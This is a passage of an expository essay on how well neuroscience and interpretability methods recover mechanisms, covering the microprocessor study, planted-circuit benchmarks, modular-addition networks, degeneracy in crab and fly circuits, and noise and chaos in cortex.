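In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) actually ran the experiment, using the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, were connected. Unlike the worm's connectome, this map was enough for an accurate simulation, because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Jonas and Kording treated three video games,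 Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing, and could read the state of every transistor at every moment.

Engineers can describe this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers, which are small stores on the chip. An adder made of logic gates does the sum, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

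An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections also sorted the transistors around three registers of a microprocessor into types. Some of these types matched real roles, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the types did not show how the chip computes.

Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

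| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The experiment identifies which transistors Donkey Kong needs in order to start, but it does not show what those transistors do. Without some of the 186 transistors, Donkey Kong fails while the other two games still start. Yet no part of the chip is devoted to Donkey Kong, which is a list of instructions stored outside the processor. The transistors belong to general-purpose components such as adders. One of them might serve an instruction that Donkey Kong uses before its first frame and the other two games do not. Disabling it would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop any fourth game that needed the same instruction early on. A neuroscientist who found that the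 loss of one neuron abolished one behaviour would be tempted to assign the neuron to that behaviour, but the same reasoning would wrongly label some of the 186 as Donkey Kong transistors.

Some of the 1,565 transistors in the first row might matter later in a game, or have a substitute that takes over, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that they do nothing. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, which uses the chip study as its example, warns that damage in one place can alter activity in distant places with no direct connection to it. Removing every part one at a time can therefore still give misleading results.

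Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a pulse and compared the pulse rates with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The five they present as examples have no direct role in setting it, and the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

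The remaining methods also produced results that resembled findings about brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Recordings of neurons show the same combination. Average activity had different rhythms in different regions of the chip, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Under Granger causality, one signal counts as a cause of another if its past helps to predict the other. This method correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

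Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which summarises many recordings with a few underlying signals. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some of the six followed the clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are real features of the processor, but knowing about them does not explain how it adds two numbers.

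### How much the chip shows about brains

Methods that do poorly on a chip might still work on a brain. In the blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist argues that engineers deliberately make the levels of a computer independent, so that the same program can run on different hardware. There is therefore little reason to expect a transistor's activity to reveal much about the game a chip is running. Brains change gradually, with no designer to keep the levels separate, and the blogger thinks this ties the activity of their parts more closely to the world. That would explain why neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to one famous person, and can erase particular memories in animals. Training also adjusts artificial networks gradually, and researchers have found many interpretable units in these networks too. This is a plausible reason to expect tuning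 curves to be more informative in brains and networks than in chips, though the blogger adds that such successes fall well short of a thorough mechanistic account of either.

Jonas and Kording accept that their results may not apply to brains, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is small, it has one type of transistor where the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it does exactly the same thing every time.

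Another objection is that three games, simulated only while they start up, use little of what a processor can do. Jonas and Kording agree, and say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that simpler, custom-written code might make this possible in future, but that neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one function of its brain. The study therefore tests the methods under the conditions in which neuroscientists normally use them. Better experiments or better theories might well have succeeded. For example, anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

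Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed the same chip's transistors one by one and noted which others changed almost immediately. They then trained an artificial network to recognise cause and effect from ordinary recordings of transistors in one half of the chip, and tested it on those in the other half. The network identified causes better than Granger causality and other standard methods, even though only about 300 of 36,000 pairs in a typical stretch of recording were causally related. But it had learned from many examples with known answers, which are scarce for brains. A list of which transistors affect which others also does not by itself explain how the chip adds.

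Two conclusions survive these objections, and neither depends on chips resembling brains. Jonas and Kording had a complete and noiseless record of the chip, but standard analyses of it did not yield an explanation, so complete data are not sufficient for one. The chip does have an explanation, which electrical engineering students learn, so a method's failure on a brain or an artificial network does not prove that the system cannot be explained.

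### Artificial networks with planted programs

Lindsay considers artificial neural networks better than a computer chip for testing neuroscience methods, because they share basic features with the brain. Several studies of these networks have already cast doubt on one popular method, measuring how sharply individual units are tuned. They found that sharp tuning matters much less for a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and sometimes goes with worse performance.

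Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so one way to test an analysis method is to use a network built to work in a known way. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reports what fraction of the symbols so far are x. For the sequence x, a, x, b, it should output 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. One component of the network marks each symbol as x or not x, and a second averages the marks. Together they form the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the behaviour.

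The weights Tracr produces look nothing like those produced by training. InterpBench, a collection of test networks first released in 2024, therefore uses training to make more realistic versions. The training procedure copies a component's activity from one input into a run on another, and penalises the network unless its output changes as it would in the planted program. For example, if the marks for a, a, a, b replace those for x, a, x, b, every output should drop to zero. A further penalty discourages components outside the circuit from contributing to the output. The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary network, but researchers know what each component of the circuit does.

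Lindsay warns that researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with a discovery that they partly supplied themselves, and that hand-picked examples favour methods that find simple, familiar mechanisms. She would prefer researchers to use a method to form a hypothesis about an ordinary trained network and then test it with new interventions.

### How a network added numbers modulo 113

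In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The network was trained on about 30 per cent of all possible pairs. It first memorised these, and learned to answer the rest only much later in training. The researchers had not programmed in a method for adding, and they studied the network's weights and activity to find the procedure it had learned.

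They found that the network represents each number as a position on several dials. On dial k, the number n sits at an angle of

360° × k × n / 113

The network used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first dial, leaving out full turns, 70 is at 242.12° and 60 is at 156.11°. These angles add up to 398.23°, which is 38.23° after subtracting a full turn, the same position as 17.

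The network does not hold the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines. It can combine these with an identity from school trigonometry. With x = 242.12° and y = 156.11°,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
= (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405)
≈ 0.786

which is the cosine of 38.23°. A matching identity gives the sine, 0.619. The network then scores every possible answer c, whose angle on the dial is z, by

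cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The score is highest, at 1, when z equals x + y, so 17 scores highest. But on this dial the wrong answer, 25, is only about 3° away and scores 0.998. The other dials separate the two answers because they place the numbers in a different order. On the dial with k = 35, for example, 25 scores −0.990. If all five dials count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

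Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways, because it could have fit a network that worked differently. The weights that read in the numbers used only a few frequencies. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 behaved almost exactly as predicted by a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units' activity with the formula's values left the network as accurate as before. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output made the network's predictions worse, while removing everything except those five improved them.

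The last two checks are interventions, so this counts as a mechanistic explanation and not just a description of patterns in the data. It also meets Lindsay's stricter standard, since the researchers did not build the algorithm into the network and few people would have guessed it. However, the network was tiny and its task had a clear mathematical structure. Other networks can solve modular addition with other algorithms, so the explanation applies to the network they studied and not to modular addition in general.

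### Tests of interpretability methods in 2025 and 2026

Nanda's team did much of its work by hand. In 2026, Khan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do such work on 84 InterpBench networks, whose circuits had 163 components in total. The researchers told the agents which components belonged to each circuit but not what task the network performed. The agents examined each component, proposed a role for it and wrote code to test the proposal. The best agent assigned 79 per cent of the components to the right one of five general roles. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. Another agent correctly described the whole network's task in 83 per cent of cases. Detailed descriptions of the components were much less reliable, with an average score of at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed, and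 went wrong more often in testing them than in forming them. The circuits were very small, averaging about two components each.

Automatic search needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. To judge a proposed circuit, researchers commonly leave it running and replace the signals from the rest of the network with signals from another input, averages or zeros. The closer the output stays to that of the intact network, the higher the circuit's "faithfulness" score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this score. They took known circuits, including ten from InterpBench, and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some of the connections for others. Then they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact network on new inputs.

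When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the circuit that did worse on this measure got the higher score in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the InterpBench task. Using zeros as replacements could produce far more errors. On one task, an altered circuit scored higher than the known circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons, and in those cases the altered circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The replacement signals seem to be part of the cause, because they make the circuit run under conditions that do not arise in the intact network. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the right circuit scored higher in 96. Their own measure also relies on replacement signals, and it compares answers rather than mechanisms, so a circuit could do well on it and still be the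 wrong explanation.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty measures of how well an explanation fits a system, using ten systems with agreed explanations. Studies from 2025, one of them by members of the same team, had already shown that measures popular in interpretability accept false explanations. The team also made broken versions of each system, which the explanation no longer fitted, and checked whether each measure could distinguish them from the original. Measures based only on comparing outputs were unreliable, as were those based on finding the explanation's variables in the system's activity. The reliable measures were based on matching interventions on the explanation and the system. With a cash register, for example, one would set the carry to 1 in the written procedure, force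 the carry wire on in the machine, and see whether both give the same total.

Even these measures worked reliably only if they also disturbed the parts that the explanation leaves out, since leaving a part out implies that it does not matter. Geng's results suggest that researchers have to choose those disturbances carefully. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that passed every test on all ten systems and can need as few as 30 interventions. It only grades explanations that researchers already have, and the team had to match the explanation's variables to the system's parts by hand in each of the ten systems.

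## Different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour

Two systems can produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Biologists call this degeneracy. It makes it hard to infer a mechanism from behaviour, as the builders of the Hiroshima worm had to do. A mechanism is identifiable if the available data rule out all the alternatives.

Even two-step chains can produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms. In chain A, a middle unit doubles the input and an output unit triples the result. Chain B triples first and doubles second. Both multiply any input by six, so an observer cannot tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. An intervention on the middle unit can distinguish them. Adding 1 to its value while keeping the input fixed raises the output by 3 in chain A and by 2 in chain B. This increase equals the second weight, and dividing 6 by it gives the first.

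The weights can therefore be identified with access to the middle unit, but not from the two ends alone. An input of 5 makes the middle unit 10 in chain A and 15 in chain B, so reading that unit would also work, but only if the instrument has a known scale. For example, the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein shows that a neuron has become more active but doesn't directly give its firing rate.

### One rhythm from many circuits

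Much of the evidence for degeneracy in nervous systems comes from crabs and lobsters. A cluster of about 30 neurons, called the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the animal's stomach by firing in rhythms that continue even in a dish. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They combined five or six variants of each neuron, which differed in their ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane), with five or six strengths for each synapse, giving 20,250,000 circuits.

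About 20 per cent of the model circuits produced a rhythm with the neurons firing in the right order. The researchers then compared the timing with recordings from lobsters, and about 450,000 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, fell within the natural range on every measure. These percentages depend on which values the researchers chose to try, so they do not give the chance that a randomly built circuit would work. The successful circuits were spread widely across those values, and circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms could have very different synapse strengths and ion channels.

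*Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons in different animals* (Schulz, Goaillard and Marder, 2006) also reports variation in real crabs. The strength of three potassium currents in the same identified neuron varied two- to fourfold from one animal to the next.

Stress can reveal differences between systems that behave alike under normal conditions. Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes*, warmed ganglia taken from crabs. Between 7 and 23 °C, the rhythm sped up as the temperature rose, but the neurons kept almost the same relative timing in every animal. At higher temperatures, the rhythm became less regular and its timing varied more between crabs, especially among those used to cold water. In extreme heat the rhythm broke down, but it recovered when the researchers cooled the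 tissue. Heat changes every ion channel and synapse, though not all by the same amount, so it disturbs the steps inside the mechanism. The experiment did not show which hidden differences made the ganglia diverge.

When different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, the same treatment may have different effects on animals that looked identical beforehand. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, tested a way around this problem in simulation. They built 200 networks for controlling a four-legged gait from model neurons like the crab's, with ion channel densities that varied up to fivefold. Earlier work had found that making the same change to every such neuron gives unreliable results. Their controller instead adjusted each neuron according to its own state, and the networks switched reliably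 from a gallop to a trot.

The controller used three numbers per neuron, calculated from the densities of its seven types of ion channel. These numbers predict whether the neuron will fire steadily or in bursts, which researchers can't read directly from the separate densities. If the same holds for living neurons, researchers could predict a circuit's behaviour without first working out which of the possible combinations of channels produces it.

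### How many neurons one has to record

A connectome rules out many possible mechanisms but leaves others, as Lappalainen's 50 models of the fly's visual system showed. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how much recording it takes to remove the ambiguity. They used an artificial network, the teacher, in place of the brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's exact connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how steeply each one responds to its input.

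When the researchers trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with quite different internal activity. When they trained it to reproduce recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons came to match as well. The number of recordings needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the teacher's activity, not on the total number of neurons. For example, if the activity of ten thousand neurons mixes twenty patterns, researchers need on the order of twenty recordings. A student that didn't share the teacher's connections could match the recorded neurons and still get the others wrong.

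This is encouraging for brain research because it suggests that a modest set of recordings could make up for what a connectome lacks, and vice versa. But the teacher and student were the same type of network, whereas anyone modelling an animal also has to choose the equations for its neurons. In Randi's worms, some signals also travelled outside the wiring.

The number of rival mechanisms also depends on how closely two behaviours must agree to count as the same. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a published simulation of 4,604 neurons from the fly's nerve cord, in which stimulating one neuron makes the motor neurons produce a walking rhythm. Other researchers had already reduced the circuit to 148 neurons, consisting of the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which relay signals between other neurons.

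Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much of the rhythm's quality a reduced circuit loses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the loss over 32 random variations of the neurons' properties. The 148-neuron circuit had a loss of 0.017. Removing any one of its three interneurons raised the loss to 0.912. But the search also found two other circuits, of 148 and 149 neurons, that work without one of the three.

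| Circuit | Average loss | Acceptable at 0.05 | Acceptable at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 148 neurons | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative, 148 neurons | 0.078 | No | Yes |
| Alternative, 149 neurons | 0.090 | No | Yes |

A researcher who tolerates a loss of 0.05 would conclude that the smallest circuit is unique, while one who tolerates 0.10 would find at least three. The result also depends on averaging the loss over the 32 variations. In the worst variation the published circuit lost 0.332, so it would fail a rule that the loss must stay within 0.05 on every variation.

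The best circuit also depends on exactly which behaviour is required. The team searched for circuits that produced a good average rhythm, and for circuits that produced a rhythm in a sufficient share of the motor neurons. The best circuits it found for the two requirements had only 3 of their 11 optional neurons in common.

All these results are about the simulation, not living flies, and there may be more circuits to find. There are nearly 15 billion ways to choose three extra neurons from the 4,459 candidates, and Mahdavi and colleagues do not claim that the published choice is the only good one.

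### Clocks and pizzas

Artificial networks also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms on command. In some switches, activity moved to different units. In others, a shift in average activity changed the network's oscillation speed, or the units changed their relative timing so that some rhythms cancelled out in the total. The mechanism behind a given switch varied from one training run to the next. In all 20 networks, however, the slowest rhythm had a largely separate population of units.

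Researchers have worked out the different procedures networks use for modular addition in enough detail to compare them. The network that Nanda's team explained placed numbers on dials and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and found that similar networks often use another, which they named the pizza. Their networks added modulo 59, but an ordinary clock face with 12 at the top can show how the two algorithms differ.

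The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of a straight line between the two numbers. The numbers 1 and 3 sit at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint lies at 60°. For 12 and 4, at 0° and 120°, the midpoint also lies at 60°, but nearer the centre. For 6 and 10 it lies at 240°, directly opposite. These pairs all add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints fall on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, or equivalently which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This needs only absolute values, which simple units compute easily, rather than the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires.

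The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre itself, which lies on every line, so the pizza algorithm cannot tell what they add up to. Pairs that are nearly opposite give a weak signal for the same reason. If x, y and z are the angles of the two numbers and of a possible answer, the scores are approximately

clock: cos(x + y − z)

pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. The pizza gives it 0.87 when the inputs are 1 and 3, 0.5 when they are 12 and 4, and 0 when they are 5 and 11, which are opposite each other on the circle. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

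Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They took two trained networks that both added perfectly and restricted each to one of its circles. The first network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while distance made no difference to the second network's accuracy. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the first network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

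A network's design partly determined which algorithm it learned. Transformers have a component called attention, which networks can use to combine information from different positions in the input and to multiply. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. But only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained.

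*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, one can recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 14 leave 2 when divided by 3, and several leave 3 when divided by 5, but only 8 does both. In both pizza and clock networks, groups of units similarly favour answers at different spacings, and together they pick out the sum. In a pizza network that adds modulo 59, for instance, one group favours answers about four apart.

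The clock and the pizza combine partial clues in the same way but get each clue differently, so whether they count as one mechanism or two depends on which step we want to explain. Only the finer description, which treats them as two, predicts which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

### Rival explanations of a single network

The networks in these examples differed from one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether even a single network has a unique explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They wanted to know which way a network used, and which of its units carried out each step.

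Even a single unit's function can be ambiguous. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. Its activity fits OR perfectly if a researcher counts totals of 1 and 2 as "true", but it fits AND just as well if the researcher counts only 2 as "true".

In one network with two hidden layers of three units each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also took two algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

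As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each function. The team also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

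These counts are less troubling than they sound. The researchers knew every weight in the networks, so they knew what each unit did with its inputs, but they were unsure how to summarise it. A circuit that still works after the researcher deletes everything else can compute XOR on its own, but in the intact network many of the 85 circuits may contribute to the output. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a circuit has to get few cases right to count as correct.

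Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which should eliminate some rival explanations. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough to choose between rivals, since the next simplest may need only one more unit. They accept that large models may behave differently from their toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

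In larger networks researchers cannot list every circuit, so they use search methods that return one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues report in *Certified Circuits* (2026) that replacing a few of the examples used in the search with equivalent ones, or just rewording the prompts given to a language model, can produce a substantially different circuit. They propose running the search 1,000 times, leaving out a random selection of examples each time, and keeping only the parts found in almost every run. At their usual settings for images, this mathematically guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example will not change the circuit.

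The unstable parts that drop out are often irrelevant. In the circuit for digital watches, many of them responded to hands and wrists. On ordinary photographs, the stable circuits used 34 per cent of the network's channels (groups of units that detect the same feature) and recognised 95 per cent of the images. Circuits found by the usual method used 70 per cent of the channels and recognised 83 per cent of the images.

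A circuit's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it explains the network. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. On one set of difficult photographs, the whole network was right 7 per cent of the time and the stable circuits were right 94 per cent of the time. A circuit that succeeds so often where the network fails cannot be a full description of what the network does with those images. Stability also doesn't make an explanation unique. A search that always returned the same one of Méloux's 85 circuits would be perfectly stable, even though the other 84 would still work.

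### Which rivals a test can separate

Most of these rival mechanisms make different predictions. Clock and pizza networks fail on different sums when a researcher restricts them to one circle. Two crabs with the same rhythm may respond differently to heat, and their ion channels can be measured. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks, a few more recordings were enough to tell the mechanisms apart. The ambiguity is temporary when better experiments would decide between them, though it can look permanent to someone who considers only one kind of data. For example, it is mathematically impossible to tell the two chains apart from input and output alone, but an intervention can distinguish them.

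Rival explanations sometimes describe the same mechanism, so there is no need to choose between them. "Not both inputs are true" and "at least one input is false" are the same condition, and swapping the names of two units does not change the circuit. Physicists can usually translate between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics by a standard procedure, and most would call them two ways of writing the same theory, although Méloux and colleagues mention them as incompatible theories with identical predictions.

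A principled limit arises only if two accounts disagree about how the world is but agree about the result of every possible observation and intervention. Newton's mechanics gives a standard philosophical example. It predicts exactly the same events whether the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a constant speed, so no experiment within that theory could reveal which is true. (Many philosophers and physicists conclude that there is no such fact to reveal, which would turn this too into one state of affairs described twice.)

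None of the studies of crabs, flies or artificial networks found rival accounts like these. Researchers can read and change every unit and weight in an artificial network, so it is hard to see how two accounts of them could disagree without a detectable difference. Two such accounts of a brain would have to disagree about something that no experiment on the brain could ever detect. Even then, both would correctly predict the effect of changing any part, so scientists would have a working mechanistic explanation without knowing which version was true.

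## Noise and sensitivity to small differences

Someone who knows how a system works may still be unable to predict exactly what it will do next. When an animal sees the same picture twice, the same neuron usually responds with a different number of pulses, or spikes. This variability can come from parts that behave randomly, from fixed rules that magnify tiny differences, or from causes that nobody measured. Only some of these limit prediction permanently, so the variability alone does not establish some writers' view that brains carry an uncertainty no research will remove.

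### Random parts and chaotic rules

Synapses are partly random. A spike that reaches a synapse may or may not release a packet of the chemical that carries the signal onward, and the packets vary in size. Ion channels also open and close at random. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* (2012) compares these sources in a detailed simulation of one neuron from the hippocampus. Random packet release made spike timing vary by 2.5 milliseconds on average, while the ion channels made it vary by 0.15 milliseconds at most.

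A system can be chaotic without any randomness. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. After eight steps, 0.300 becomes 0.8 and 0.301 becomes 0.056. The rule is fixed, but each step doubles the gap between the two runs until they no longer resemble each other.

In a chaotic system, a small error δ in the starting state grows on average to δe<sup>λt</sup> after a time t. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster will tolerate, the forecast remains useful for a time

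T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. T is the prediction horizon. Suppose λ is 10 per second, the initial error is one part in a million and the tolerance is 1. Then T is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4 seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.7 seconds. A forecast for a whole minute would require the starting state to some 260 decimal places. (Computational irreducibility is a different problem, which can arise even for someone who knows the starting state perfectly.)

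The value of λ here is only illustrative, but the logarithm has the same effect at any positive value. One can always add decimal places in a mathematical model, but chance events at a brain's synapses keep adding new errors, so better instruments cannot reduce the forecaster's error below a certain size. If the brain is also chaotic, it soon magnifies those errors, and the horizon becomes a limit in principle on exact prediction. Otherwise, the errors may fade before they matter.

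Restarting a system from exactly the same state would distinguish randomness from chaos, since a chaotic system without random parts would repeat itself. Nobody can reset a brain this way, and irregular firing does not show which of the two is the cause. In the model described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (2011), the output neurons fire by fixed rules, but their spike times differ from trial to trial. The spikes look much like a Poisson process, in which a spike is equally likely at every moment regardless of what happened before. This is true even when the network sustains its own activity without outside noise.

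### What one extra spike does

If cortex is chaotic, a single extra spike should eventually change the activity of many neurons. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated from recordings in the whisker area of rat cortex that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it directly connects to. They also detected a rise in the firing rate of the surrounding network after a single spike.

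If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, the next step would add 784. Inhibition keeps total activity from exploding, but which neurons fire, and when, could still change. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. That is a sizeable fraction of the roughly 15 millivolts that typically separate a neuron's resting voltage from its firing threshold. They called these variations "pure noise" and concluded that cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes, rather than their exact timing, carries the information. Exact timing could carry information if neurons received large, sudden, coordinated inputs that overcame the noise, but the team found these to be very rare.

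Theorists had shown decades earlier that large networks can be chaotic without any random parts. In 1988, Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied a network whose units obey

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = −x<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> J<sub>ij</sub> tanh(x<sub>j</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the total input to unit i, which fades by itself, and tanh is an S-shaped function that turns a unit's input into its output. The weights J<sub>ij</sub> are random numbers, fixed at the start, with mean zero and variance g²/N for a network of N units, so g sets the strength of the connections. In a very large network, activity dies away if g is below 1, but if g is above 1, activity fluctuates irregularly forever and small differences grow.

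Later work added a random outside input to each unit. Shen and Hu (2025) explain in *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* that this input raises the value of g at which chaos begins. It also creates an intermediate range where the network is unstable from moment to moment but not chaotic, because small differences do not keep growing in the long run. In the rat experiment, an extra spike that at first produces many more is therefore evidence of instability, but it does not prove that λ is positive.

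Other recordings suggest that cortex can respond reliably to strong input. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from the whisker region of cortex in mice that were actively touching objects. More than 70 per cent of spikes came within milliseconds of a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than in a Poisson process, and often as little as is mathematically possible. Some variation is unavoidable if a neuron averages 0.6 spikes per touch, because it cannot fire a fraction of a spike. The variance is lowest, at 0.24, when the neuron fires once on 60 per cent of touches and not at all on the rest, while a Poisson process would give 0.6. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (2022) also disputes the case for a pure rate code. It cites recordings in which a neuron's voltage stays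 quiet and then jumps briefly, as though many of its inputs had fired together.

A third view is that cortex operates on the border between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself, a condition physicists call criticality. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while filming 100 to 300 neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more than before, whereas earlier studies had estimated that a spike influences fewer than 1 per cent of nearby neurons. Using the neighbours' activity, a program correctly identified which of up to ten neurons the researchers had stimulated in about 60 per cent of cases, but this information vanished soon after the light went off.

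Ribeiro and colleagues obtained similar responses from a simulation in which each spike triggers, on average, about one more. That figure does not directly contradict the 28 spikes in the rat, because the simulation contained only excitatory units and counted something different. The quick loss of information does not rule out chaos either. In a chaotic network, an added spike could alter later activity differently on every trial, and a program that looks for a consistent effect would miss the change. In Shen and Hu's model, one statistical pattern often read as a sign of criticality also appears throughout the chaotic range. It is therefore still unclear whether cortex is chaotic, and the answer may differ between a resting animal and one that is touching something.

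### Movements mistaken for noise

Much of the variability that neuroscientists had attributed to noise turned out to have measurable causes. In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice while filming each mouse's face. The mice were in darkness for most recordings and faced a blank grey screen for the rest, so changing images could not explain the activity. They ran, sniffed and moved their whiskers freely.

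The researchers first asked how much of the activity was independent noise in individual neurons. They divided the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns that rose and fell in both. In the strongest pattern, only 3 per cent of the variation was independent noise. They then tried to predict the activity from the video. Sixteen features of the mouse's facial movements predicted 21 per cent of the total variance, or 31 per cent of the variance the two groups shared. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movement alone had predicted about half as much.

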